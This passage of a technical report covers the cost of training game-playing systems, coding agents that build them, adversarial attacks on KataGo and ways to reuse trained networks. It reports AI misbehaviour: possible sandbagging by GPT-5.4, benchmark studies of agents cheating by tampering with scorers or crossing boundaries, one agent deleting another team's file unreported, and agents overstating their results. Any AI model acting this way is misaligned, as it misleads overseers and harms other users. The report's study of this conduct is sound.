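These accounts predate coding agents that could do such work. Sherwood, Aybar and Kaplan (April 2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Can Now Implement an AlphaZero Self-Play Machine Learning Pipeline*, asked four agents to build an AlphaZero-style system for Connect Four in three hours on consumer hardware. Each agent had eight trials. Within the three hours, the agent had to implement the rules, the search, the network and the training loop, and also train the system. The finished players then played each other in a tournament, with a Connect Four solver as a fixed reference point.

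Claude Opus 4.7 produced a system that beat the solver when moving first in seven of its eight trials, and no other agent did so in more than two. The solver makes no mistakes, so a first player that gives up its forced win even once cannot get it back. If Opus 4.7 and the next-best agent were equally good, a gap this wide would appear about 4% of the time. With only eight trials, though, Opus 4.7's true success rate could be anywhere from about 53% to 98%.

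When Sherwood and colleagues began developing the task in January 2026, no agent could do it reliably. For comparison, AlphaZero.jl's final run alone took 15 to 30 hours. The tests were different, however, and a system that wins a game against the solver may still blunder in positions it never reached, since a game follows one line of play.

GPT-5.4 left part of its three hours unused, so its results don't show what it could have achieved. It may have judged unfinished work complete, or it may tend to stop early. A more worrying possibility is sandbagging, deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. The unused time alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

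Other experiments show that how early an agent stops can depend on its model. In *Compiled Agency* (Huang and Xiao, 2026), coding agents had no stated deadline and wrote programs to play games. Agents that had not yet seen their program succeed tended to stop after processing a certain amount of text. This amount differed 13-fold between models and hardly depended on the game.

The stated time limit also affects how well an agent performs. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026), an agent with almost identical instructions performed quite differently after the same amount of time under different total time limits. A team using an agent for training work should therefore try more than one limit before concluding that the agent cannot do the job.

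### Harder games and unfamiliar rules

Connect Four is a favourable case because it is small and solved, and an agent may have seen many published AlphaZero programs for it. The Connect Four study therefore mostly measures the labour of repeating a known result, and a new objective requires more.

Huang and Xiao included a roguelike (a dungeon-exploration game) that no model could have seen, because its author had never published or shared it. They also used StarCraft II and a free version of the strategy game Civilization. Each agent received a description of the game, a basic interface to it and an empty file, but no example code. It had to write a program that could play without further help from the AI model. Huang and Xiao describe these programs as controllers written in code, not trained networks, so their study tests agents' engineering and experimentation but not self-play training.

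The table shows the share of test games that the finished programs won.

| Game and opponent | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished roguelike | 39% | 85% | 98% |
| StarCraft II, "Elite" built-in opponent | 0% | 59% | 92% |
| StarCraft II, strongest built-in opponent, which cheats | – | 0% | 69% |
| Civilization, one opponent at normal difficulty | – | 5% | 100% |

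GPT-6 Astra's sessions on the roguelike took 0.5 to 1.1 hours and cost about $15 each, compared with 1.5 to 7.5 hours and $73 for Fable 5. A hand-written Dota bot in 2017 took an engineer three months and still lost to reasonable human players. The newer programs only had to beat the opponents that come with the games, which is far easier than beating 99.8% of ranked humans, as AlphaStar did. Still, an attempt now costs so little that a team with a new objective should first ask an agent to write a program, and pay for training only if the program doesn't play well enough.

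The agents did much of the debugging that used to take people weeks. In one StarCraft session, a win took almost all of the allowed time. The agent replayed the game with extra measurements and found that its army was wandering around because it had no record of where the enemy's buildings were. The agent added a systematic search of the map, and the next win took 67% less time. The finished program won 14 of its 16 test games.

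A correct repair did not always lead to a strong program. In a Civilization session, newly built settlers kept disappearing. The agent twice added escorts to protect them from attack, then found in the game's log that the settlers had disbanded for lack of food. It fixed the rule and confirmed the fix, but its program won only 2 of 16 games. Another agent, GPT-5.6-sol, worked on an easier version of Civilization for about 190 hours, tried some 300 versions of its program and won no games. Two other sessions with the same model and task won 12 and 16 games. As with training runs, a team that has the budget should start several sessions and keep the best result.

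Agents that had to write the roguelike program in one attempt, without playing the game, won at most 27% of games on average. Letting them run experiments in the game raised their win rate by 10 to 78 percentage points, depending on the model.

*EvoPolicyGym* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) strictly limited those experiments. Agents could play each of 16 standard reinforcement-learning tasks only 128 times while improving a program for it, which is far less experience than the 40 billion turns of the Generals.io run. GPT-5.5 finished first or second on every task. Weaker agents sometimes learned nothing useful. In a maze where the player must find a key and open a door, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.99 and 0.98, while MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0, the same as random play. Each agent ran only once per task, so small differences between agents mean little.

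Chess is as well documented as Connect Four but takes a much larger program to play well. In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, Acher and Jézéquel (2026) had agents write 34 chess programs in 17 programming languages without giving them any chess knowledge. A first working version in a common language typically cost $2 to $30. The best programs were rated between 1900 and 2100, about the level of a strong club player and far below AlphaZero. They use conventional search and hand-written evaluation, so they needed no training. A few agents cheated by calling an existing chess library instead of writing the rules themselves.

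None of these three studies had an agent train a network by self-play on an unfamiliar game. People have done this on a small scale. *Training an AlphaZero-Style AI for a New Board Game* describes two friends who built computer opponents for a board game that one of them had put online. One wrote a traditional search program, and the other used a consumer GPU to train an AlphaZero-style system, which was much stronger than the search program. The method therefore works without published research on the game, and agents can already implement it for Connect Four. An agent could probably train a network for a small new board game too, but it would have fewer published settings to copy and no solver to check its work against.

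### Agents that run training experiments

The most detailed evidence on agents that run long training projects comes from post-training, the work of turning a raw language model into one that follows instructions and solves problems. In March 2026, *PostTrainBench* reported that recent agents could choose the data, manage the experiments and write entire training loops for models of up to 4 billion parameters.

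By October, a team of agents had matched a commercial developer's result. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 eight GPUs each and told them only to raise the test score of the raw model Qwen3-4B-Base as high as possible, with no research advice from people. After 104 hours, the model's average score on six kinds of task had risen from 15.9 to 67.3, compared with 66.5 for the developer's own instruction-following version. On a second set of tests, hidden from the agents, their model scored 48.2 and the developer's scored 47.9. The agents' model was better than the instruction-following version at multi-step tasks and worse at logic and mathematics. It scored well below the developer's best reasoning version, which reached 80.5 on the first set of tests and 63.0 on the second.

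The agents found and fixed the kind of silent fault that had delayed Rahtz for months. One agent noticed that its model got stuck repeating itself in tests, and that reinforcement learning didn't fix this. In most of the tests, the model always chose the most likely next word. In training, it picked words with some randomness, so it rarely got stuck and never learned to avoid repeating itself. The agent had the model generate a quarter of its training answers the way it did in most of the tests, and rebuilt the set of training problems. Its next model scored 57.3, up from 49.7.

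The whole project cost about $11,800, of which the agents' own computing was $1,074. Zhou and colleagues' records also show where the time went.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Time the agents spent waiting for jobs | 87% |
| Time the agents spent reasoning | 3.6%, or 15 hours in total |
| Typical length of one agent turn | 4 seconds |
| Typical reinforcement-learning job | 1.6 hours |
| GPU time lost waiting for an agent | Less than 1% |

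Agents can therefore save most of the working hours in such a project but little calendar time, because they have to wait for training runs just as Rahtz did. Progress also became more expensive. The score reached about 50 after $1,100 of spending and about 60 after $2,400, but the last six points cost another $8,000.

The $11,800 doesn't include the labour of the people who built the agents' working environment. Zhou and colleagues wrote the tools for starting jobs, the protected tests and the starter code, which raised the score to 36.4 without any research. After earlier projects, they had also read the agents' records to find slow steps and confusing commands, and improved the tools. Most of OpenAI's Dota team did similar work. A team with a new game would need to do much of this work again, although agents can help with it too. Truong and colleagues showed, for instance, that agents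 can write a small simulator.

People also had to vary the training data and check it. All four agents settled on the same main source within the first hour and tried few alternatives. They noticed when data had the wrong format or length, but rarely checked whether the answers in it were correct.

Agents also tend to overrate their finished work. Huang and Xiao compared 21 final claims about a program's success rate with the results of hidden tests, and 18 were too high. Acher and Jézéquel's agents overestimated the ratings of their chess programs by 200 to 1,100 points, mainly because they played too few games and allowed too little time per move. An agent that relies on such estimates may stop too soon or keep a change that made the program worse.

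New test cases can help coding agents write better programs. Huang and Xiao paused Fable 5's sessions on the roguelike and continued each one in two copies, one with the test games it had already used and one with new ones. In all nine pairs that finished, the copy with new games produced the better program, by an average of 12.4 percentage points. The same change had no measurable effect on Claude Opus 5, most of whose programs already won every game, or on Sonnet 5, which often ignored the test games.

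## Testing whether the system has learned the objective

A figure for the work or compute used in training means little without the level of play that the team reached. Jones found that a weaker Hex agent can take a tenth of the compute, so two teams could accurately report compute figures ten times apart for a "strong" Hex player. Teams establish the level with tests that range from beating a random player to matching perfect play, and a system can do well on most of these tests and still have a serious weakness.

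### From random opponents to the best humans

Random and scripted opponents take almost no work or compute, so most teams start with them. Beating them shows that the training works at least somewhat, but it is weak evidence that the system would play well against opponents that plan or adapt.

Matches against earlier versions show whether training is still helping. Stockfish's developers test new releases of the chess program this way. Stockfish 16.1 gained up to 27 Elo points over its predecessor, equivalent to scoring about 54% against it. But versions that learned from similar games may share weaknesses that these matches don't reveal. A new version can also beat an old one by exploiting flaws specific to that version, without improving against other opponents.

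The Generals.io agent's results on the public ladder are good evidence because ranked play against people brings in opponents with many different styles. But most people on a ladder want to win their next game and don't spend weeks looking for a flaw in one opponent. Go players had used the program KataGo for practice and analysis since 2019, yet as far as Wang, Gleave and colleagues could tell, nobody had exploited its worst weaknesses before they did in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023).

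Systems are usually called superhuman on the basis of matches with the best humans, such as the one Ataraxos played at Stratego, but these matches tend to be short. The Go program ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. A player only as strong as the professionals would do that about once in a million attempts, so ELF OpenGo was clearly better. But a program that wins 86% of its games would also win 20 in a row about 5% of the time, so 20 games were too few to establish how often ELF OpenGo would lose.

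In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a Go program that won two of three games against professionals. A player equal to its opponents would win at least two of three games half the time, so this result is little evidence of the program's strength. They also tested the program against KataGo and on a public server before estimating that it played at the level of top humans.

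### How many games are enough

Over n games between equal players, the share that one of them wins typically differs from 50% by about 0.5/√n, which statisticians call the standard error. Researchers usually treat a difference as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because luck alone produces one that large only 5% of the time. A score of 55% reaches this threshold when

0.05 = 1.96 × 0.5 / √n, so n = (0.98 / 0.05)² ≈ 384 games.

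Even with 384 games, a player whose true win rate is 55% will score below 55% about half the time, and the test will then fail to tell that player from an even one. To make the test succeed 80% of the time, the calculation needs a further margin of 0.84 standard errors:

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05)² ≈ 780 games.

The same formula gives the number of games for other win rates.

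| True win rate | Lead in Elo points | Games needed |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 7 | 19,600 |
| 55% | 35 | 780 |
| 60% | 70 | 190 |
| 70% | 147 | 47 |

These numbers apply when there are no draws and each game is independent of the others. Two programs that always choose the same move in the same position will repeat one game, so testers usually vary the opening or add randomness. A team can easily run 780 games between two programs, but few top players would agree to play that many, and a short match with a champion can show only a large advantage.

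### Training an opponent to find weaknesses

In Go, players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo learns the game much as AlphaZero does, and it was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang and colleagues attacked it. They trained new systems with the single objective of beating a fixed copy of KataGo.

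Unlike in self-play, only the attacker learned, and it learned only from its own moves. When the attacker searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers let it run that network on any position but gave it no access to the weights. The attacker first trained against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved to a stronger one whenever it won more than half its games. In the later stages, the researchers also let KataGo search further before each move.

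Of the two attackers, the one that needed less compute took 20.4 GPU-days to train on the V100, an older data-centre GPU. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and this attacker got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. The attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, but the attacker's usual version won only 15% when KataGo examined eight continuations per move.

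The researchers stopped this attack with a simple rule that forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result. The attacker then lost all 1,000 games against the modified program. They describe the modified KataGo as about as strong as the original, which it beat in 456 of 1,000 games played without search. If none of those games were drawn, two equally strong programs would produce a score this uneven less than 1% of the time, so the rule probably weakened KataGo, by around 30 Elo points. A 50-game test would have had only about a one-in-ten chance of detecting this difference.

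The researchers then trained a second attacker against the modified KataGo for 2,223 GPU-days. This attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

KataGo still lost most games when it searched further. The original KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games when it searched 4,096 continuations per move, which is enough to make it much stronger than the best humans. It lost 72% of 50 games when it searched 10 million, which takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. With so few games, the true figure could be anywhere from about 58% to 83%.

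The attacker is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs. Its results against KataGo show that a system can be superhuman on average and still lose in a way a human beginner could avoid. ELF OpenGo, the program that had beaten the professionals 20–0, shares the weakness. The attacker won 3.5% of its games against it with no further training.

#### The cost of beating one opponent

Wang and colleagues estimate that training KataGo took at least 15,881 GPU-days. The ring attack took about 14% as much compute, and the passing attack took 0.13%. Tseng and colleagues later raised the estimate for KataGo to 21,681 GPU-days, which lowers the ring attack's figure to about 10%. An earlier version of the ring attacker won 94% of its games after 1,206 GPU-days of training. Training for the narrow objective of beating one fixed opponent therefore took far less compute than training that opponent to play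 Go.

Training the ring attacker took little compute compared with the ordinary way to beat the latest KataGo, which is to train an even stronger program. But it took more compute than training some strong Go programs. An early KataGo beat ELF OpenGo after 513 GPU-days, less than a quarter of the ring attacker's compute. Much of the attacker's compute went into running KataGo's long searches. The attacker played about a million training games, while KataGo had played 57 million.

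A person can repeat the attack without training another AI system. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The researcher won even after giving the program a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

#### What the defences achieved

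KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with a ring. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new version that examined 32 continuations per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, and the attacker won 47% of games against the same version when it examined 4,096 continuations per move.

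Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two defences of their own. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, in case the convolutional design caused the weakness.

| Defended system | Continuations per move | Attacker's share of wins | Attacker's compute, as a share of the defended system's |
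|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023, against a different kind of attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, against the last attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, against a newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The compute figures include the training of any earlier attacker that the new one started from. The figure in the last row is 467% because the transformer had trained for only 563 GPU-days, while the attacker used against it started from the original ring attacker, which had already used 2,223 GPU-days.

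The defences did make attacks harder. The newly trained attacker in the table won 81% of games when the defended KataGo examined 512 continuations per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Each round of defence also worked well against the attack it targeted. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers to find attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders to resist them. But most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring, which amateurs can learn to handle after a short explanation. KataGo had apparently learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general rule.

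Similar problems exist outside Go. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test of several training methods on the fighting game Street Fighter. Training against collections of opponents mostly produced players harder to exploit than one trained on the single-player game. But a newly trained opponent still learned to beat each of them more than half the time, and people could beat them fairly consistently by defending and timing low kicks.

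A team that lacks the resources to train an attacker can test the system in less demanding ways. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that needs no trained opponent and searches for situations in which a system plays badly. Neither MADRID nor a trained attacker can prove that a system has no weaknesses, because either may miss some.

### Comparing the system with perfect play

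A solver can find mistakes that no opponent has exploited. Kong and colleagues used one to check their AlphaZero-style systems in Chomp as well as Connect Four. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular board and removing it together with every square below and to the right of it. The player who takes the top-left square loses.

The researchers examined 60 self-play games on each board. They also trained a second set of systems with an extra term in the training error that rewarded the network for favouring the solver's best moves.

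| | Connect Four | Chomp, 9×10 | Chomp, 10×11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best move chosen, ordinary training | 78.5% | 60.9% | 47.4% |
| Games without a mistake, ordinary training | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Best move chosen, with the solver's help | 84.9% | 94.8% | 100% |
| Games without a mistake, with the solver's help | 0 of 60 | 34 of 60 | 60 of 60 |

In Connect Four, the ordinary system usually made its first mistake within the first three moves. In Chomp, it tended to play badly at the start and correctly near the end, when few squares remained.

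On square Chomp boards, the ordinary system found the winning move on every winning turn of the sample games. These boards have a simple winning strategy. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves two arms of equal length, and then copies each of the opponent's moves in the other arm. Adding a single column made the system fail, so a team that had tested only square boards might have wrongly concluded that its system had mastered Chomp.

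Full games can also make a system look better than it is. The system that played 60 perfect games on the 10×11 board chose a best move in only 29 of 35 positions reached by random moves. It had probably seen few such positions in training, because good players rarely reach them.

The study is weaker evidence about superhuman systems than the attacks on KataGo. The Chomp systems trained on only 7,000 games each, and the Connect Four systems trained on less than a fifth as many games as AlphaZero.jl's. Kong and colleagues call the play strong, but they didn't test their systems against people or other programs. Longer training might have closed some of the gap, since Jones's best Hex agents matched a perfect player.

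Large games such as Go have no solver, so an estimate of the work and compute needed to train a system on one should include which opponents the system was tested against and how many games they played.

### Agents that pass the test without doing the task

KataGo's attackers had to win under the rules of Go, but AI agents can sometimes pass a test without doing what the test's designers wanted. The boat-racing agent, for example, never finished its race.

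In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 AI models. The test covers 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the task, crossing a boundary, and reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one case, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

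The table combines results from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the test.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
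| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. The order of the top two models means little, because reliably distinguishing a rate of 0.8% from one of 1.1% would take about 16,000 independent runs of each model. The rates apply only to Gray Swan's scenarios, and a model may cheat more or less often on other work.

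Testers probably miss some cheating. Britain's AI Security Institute used an AI monitor to read the records of agents' work, and it treats the cheating rates it found as lower bounds because the monitor can overlook cases. All five leading models in the institute's security tests cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When the testers asked the models about the cheating afterwards, fewer than half of their answers described it as wrong.

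Cheating can make an agent seem to need far fewer resources than it does. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, had 22 models attempt 23 hacking exercises and checked the record of every attempt. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises, but some of those passes involved cheating, such as looking up published solutions. Without cheating, they solved only 26.1%. A team that counted every pass as a success would therefore underestimate the resources used per real solution by more than a third. When Kouremetis listed the forbidden shortcuts and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the models' cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some exercises by cheating.

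## Retraining an existing system instead of starting again

When KataGo's developers trained it to resist ring attacks, Wang and colleagues continued training their old attacker instead of building a new one. Much of a system's skill often remains useful when its objective changes, and a team has to judge whether that skill is worth keeping.

The work and compute needed to retrain a system depend on how similar the old and new objectives are and on what the team still has from the old system. If the team has the old network's weights, it can continue training from them. If it wants a different kind of network, it may be able to run the old policy and train the new network to copy it, or reuse the games the old policy played.

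### OpenAI Five

After its one-against-one Dota bot, OpenAI built OpenAI Five for the full game, in which each team has five characters, called heroes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a single training run from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019. On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, two games to none.

The system then played 7,257 games against the public and won 99.4% of them. Humans abandoned 3,140 of those games, and the system won 99.0% of the rest. The system played a restricted version of Dota, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written rules chose which items to buy.

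During the ten months, Dota's publisher released new versions of the game, and the engineers kept adding inputs to the network and letting it make decisions that they had previously scripted. The table shows some of the changes.

| Date | Change | Weights in the network |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2018 | Training starts | 43 million |
| 17 August | New version of Dota, with new items and abilities | 44 million |
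| 26 August | Network's memory doubles in size | 157 million |
| 27 September | More heroes | 157 million |
| 14 December | Network decides when to pay to revive a dead hero | 158 million |
| 20 December | New version of Dota, with a changed map | 158 million |
| 5 April 2019 | New version of Dota, eight days before the match with OG | 159 million |

After each change, the engineers edited the trained network so that it fitted the new game and still played as well as before, a process they called surgery, and then resumed training. Starting again each time would have been far too slow.

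#### How surgery works

Suppose one unit of the network calculates y = 2x₁ + 3x₂, and the engineers want to add a third input, x₃, such as the time until a bonus appears on the map. They change the calculation to

y = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 0 × x₃.

The new input, x₃, starts with a weight of zero, so it doesn't affect the unit's output and the system plays exactly as it did before. If the input is useful, training will move its weight away from zero.

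To add units inside the network, the engineers gave each new unit random input weights and zero output weights. The zero output weights keep the new units from disturbing the rest of the network at first. The random input weights make the new units differ from one another, because identical units would receive identical updates and learn the same things.

This method did not work for the network's memory, which feeds its outputs back into itself. The engineers used small random weights there instead, choosing the largest values that did not noticeably weaken the system's play.

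When the game itself changes, no edit to the network can guarantee equally good play. The engineers usually phased such changes in, slowly raising the share of training games that included them from none to all. They learned to do this after a failure with buyback, the option of paying gold to revive a dead hero. When they first gave the network control of buyback, they did so in every game at once, and the network used it worse than the old hand-written rule had. The network then adapted its whole strategy to games in which both sides misused buyback, and its overall skill fell. Recovering would probably have meant repeating a large amount of training.

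More than twenty surgeries succeeded, and many other attempts failed. After each surgery, the engineers ran the system for several hours without changing its weights so the training statistics could settle. They also had to edit the older versions of the system that served as opponents in a fifth of the games. Surgery could not remove inputs, so the network kept receiving some obsolete ones, fixed at a constant value.

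#### A shaped reward that hardly changed

The team wrote the reward at the start, using its members' knowledge of Dota, and later made only small adjustments. Winning was worth 5 points, and destroying one of the enemy's barracks was worth 6. A hero lost 1 point for dying and 0.6 points for killing an enemy hero. The gold and experience from a kill made up for that second deduction, because they earned generous rewards of their own.

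Three corrections kept these points from distorting play. The program subtracted the average reward of the opposing team, so that one side's gain was always the other's loss. It reduced all rewards except the one for winning by 40% for every ten minutes of play, because heroes grow stronger and would otherwise collect most of their points late in the game. And it shared rewards within the team. If ρ is what a hero earned, ρ̄ the team's average, and τ a number from 0 to 1 called team spirit, the hero received

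r = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄.

With τ = 0.3, a hero that earns 2 points while its four teammates earn nothing receives 1.52, and each teammate receives 0.12. A low τ makes it easier for an agent early in training to learn which of its own actions earned points. The researchers raised τ during training because only the team's result matters in the end.

The reward resembled the potential-based shaping described earlier but lacked its guarantee. In a small test, Berner and colleagues based the reward only on wins and losses. To their surprise, the system still learned to beat a hand-written program consistently, though it needed much more experience.

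OpenAI Five is good evidence that a network can remain usable after changes to its inputs, its size and the rules of its game. It is weaker evidence about giving a trained network a different goal, because the reward stayed nearly the same.

#### Rerun

By the match with OG, updating OpenAI Five's network had taken about 770 petaflop-days of compute, or 6.7 × 10²² FLOP. These updates made up about 30% of the cost of training, so the total was about three times what the updates cost. The GPUs that chose moves during the games accounted for another 30%, the processors that ran Dota for 30%, and everything else for 10%.

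In May 2019, the team started training a second system, called Rerun, from random weights. It used the final version of the game, the final network design and a simplified schedule of settings. Training took two months and 150 petaflop-days of compute.

Rerun took two months to train from scratch. Repeating that after each of twenty major changes would have taken 40 months, instead of the ten months it took with surgery, although the team would probably have made fewer changes if each had required so much training. Surgery also meant that the engineers always had a strong player on which to test new features. Some items matter only in expert play, so engineers can't tell whether adding them helped by testing a network that has just started learning.

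But Rerun also became a much better player. It won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, which had levelled off at a lower standard, and was still improving when the team stopped training it. Part of the gap may come from old habits that surgery preserved in OpenAI Five. However, Rerun also never trained on an outdated version of the game or under settings that the team later abandoned, so we can't tell from this comparison how much harm surgery did by itself.

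Rerun used about a fifth of the original run's compute. The sensible plan for a project of this kind is therefore to carry the weights over while the design keeps changing, and to budget about 20% more compute for one run from scratch at the end. Rerun still used 1,024 GPUs for 55 days, or about 1.35 million GPU-hours. It would have cost roughly $2.3 million in total, assuming $1 per GPU-hour and that GPUs made up 60% of the cost.

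### Copying the weights, the behaviour or the data

Surgery suits networks that grow in fairly simple ways. Agarwal and colleagues compared methods for a wider range of changes, including a switch to a different network or learning algorithm. They call this reuse of existing systems "reincarnating reinforcement learning".

The easiest method is to copy the weights and continue training. The researchers took an Atari-playing system that had almost stopped improving after 200 million frames of training, and continued training it with a newer update rule and smaller steps. After another 20 million frames, it matched a system trained from scratch with the newer rule for 400 million. On one P100, an older data-centre GPU, this meant a few hours of training instead of a week. Even counting the original 200 million frames, the reused system needed little more than half as much experience as the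 one trained from scratch.

The system did not improve when the researchers continued training with the original step size, but its score rose by 50% within a million frames when they used smaller steps.

Copying weights ties a team to the old network. To escape that, a new network, the student, can learn from an old policy, the teacher. The researchers' method, QDagger, minimises

error = ordinary learning error − λ Σₐ T(a) log S(a),

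where T(a) and S(a) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to action a. The sum is the same kind of term that trains AlphaZero's network to imitate its search, except that the old policy now takes the place of the search. The student first trains on games that the teacher recorded. It then plays for itself, and the teacher supplies the probabilities for the positions the student reaches. Meanwhile λ shrinks to zero, so the student gradually stops copying and can become better than its teacher.

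In the main test, the teacher had played each of ten Atari games for 400 million frames, and the student played each for 10 million. A student trained without the teacher reached 39% of the teacher's score. A student trained with QDagger beat the teacher in 75% of runs.

Other methods did worse. Mixing the teacher's recorded games into the student's training data, without any imitation, was only slightly better than starting from scratch. Training on the recordings before play began got the student to about half of the teacher's score. Two other imitation methods worked while the student was copying the teacher, but its score dropped sharply once it stopped. So whether reuse saves anything can depend on the method, and a failed attempt doesn't prove that the old system was useless.

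QDagger also allowed the researchers to change the network. They transferred what their improved Atari player had learned to a larger network with a better algorithm, and the new player overtook the old one within 5 million frames. The same large network trained without this transfer needed 50 million more frames, or 48 hours on a P100 GPU, to catch up with the new player.

The gain was smaller in a task where a simulated human body learns to run. The student with a teacher performed better for the first 10 million steps, after which a student without one caught up. Using the teacher saved 10 to 12 hours on one GPU but did not improve final performance. That saving is still useful to a team that plans to try dozens of settings.

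Reuse had its clearest advantage when the old system had been trained for far longer than the new team could train a replacement. One existing system, used as a teacher, steered high-altitude balloons by moving them up and down into different winds. It had trained for 40 days on many machines in a company's own simulator. Agarwal and colleagues trained each new system for 10 to 12 hours on one cloud TPU. None of the systems trained from scratch matched the teacher. With the teacher's help, one new network matched it and another did slightly better. Continuing to train the old network worked best, probably because its earlier training had covered a wider geographical area than the new simulator did.

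### A goalkeeper for a commercial football game

Most teams with a new objective want to train a much smaller system than OpenAI Five. In *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation*, Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025) trained a network that decides where the goalkeeper in the video game EA Sports FC 25 should stand and how fast to move there. The publisher, Electronic Arts, used the method in the game's next release.

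The simulator was the bottleneck, supplying only about 120 steps of experience a second. A standard learning method took four days to match the game's existing goalkeeper. The researchers cut the full training to 18 to 24 hours on a machine with one A6000, a workstation GPU, partly by having the new goalkeeper learn from recordings of the old one, even though the old one was not very good, and partly by starting with easy situations. In a test with 2,000 shots, the new goalkeeper succeeded 73% of the time and the old one 66%.

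Professional goalkeepers and the studio's testers then looked for situations that the system handled badly. For each one, the researchers built a training scenario and ran another round of 3 to 6 hours. They call these rounds fine-tuning, but each starts with new, random weights and reuses the data from earlier rounds. Half of every training batch comes from that data, and half from the new scenario.

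The table shows how often the goalkeeper succeeded after each round. The first row covers the situations from the end of the main training, and the others cover three problems the testers found.

| Test | Main training | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original situations | 90.0% | 88.0% | 88.4% | 88.6% |
| Problem 1 | 28.4% | 77.6% | 70.4% | 69.0% |
| Problem 2 | 13.8% | 0.1% | 60.4% | 49.2% |
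| Problem 3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 14.0% |

Each round fixed the problem it was aimed at, as far as possible. Sestini and colleagues think 14% is close to the best any goalkeeper could do on problem 3. But every round after the first also undid some of the earlier repairs, and the first round wiped out the little success the system had on problem 2.

One repair took about a fifth as long as full training. Three repairs take 9 to 18 hours, so a studio with a long list of faults may do better to collect them and train once on all of them. The figures also exclude the time experts spent finding the faults, building the scenarios and maintaining 344 automatic tests of the goalkeeper's behaviour.

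### When old skill hinders new learning

The goalkeeper lost its repairs through forgetting, where training on something new overwrites what the network learned before. Mixing old data into the new training reduces forgetting. A trained network can also become slow to learn anything new, even though it is large enough to do so.

A network's plasticity is its ability to keep adapting. According to *Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one sign of lost plasticity is units that have stopped responding to any input. The paper's remedy is to train a fresh, partly frozen network to imitate the old policy, then continue training with the new network. Sestini and colleagues used a more drastic remedy, erasing the goalkeeper's networks every 100,000 steps and retraining them on the stored data. This contributed more to the goalkeeper's final performance than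 any other part of their method.

Sometimes a network can still learn but no longer explores. After long training, a policy usually chooses the same action almost every time in a given situation, so when the task changes, it rarely tries a better one. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this on a simulated robot arm that had learned to reach for targets. The researchers locked the arm's first joint and continued training for a tenth as long as before.

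With the arm's usual low level of randomness, the average score stayed between −0.013 and −0.009, even when the reward included a bonus for varied actions. When the researchers reset the randomness to its starting level, the score rose to 0.045. They repeated the test 30 times, and the gap is too large to be due to chance. The reset changes one setting and uses no extra compute, so it is worth trying before abandoning an old policy.

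### Starting from a pretrained model

A team with no old system of its own can often start from someone else's. Developers first train language models on enormous amounts of text, a stage called pretraining, before giving them a specific objective. Many pretrained models are free to download.

#### Reinforcement learning with an automatic checker

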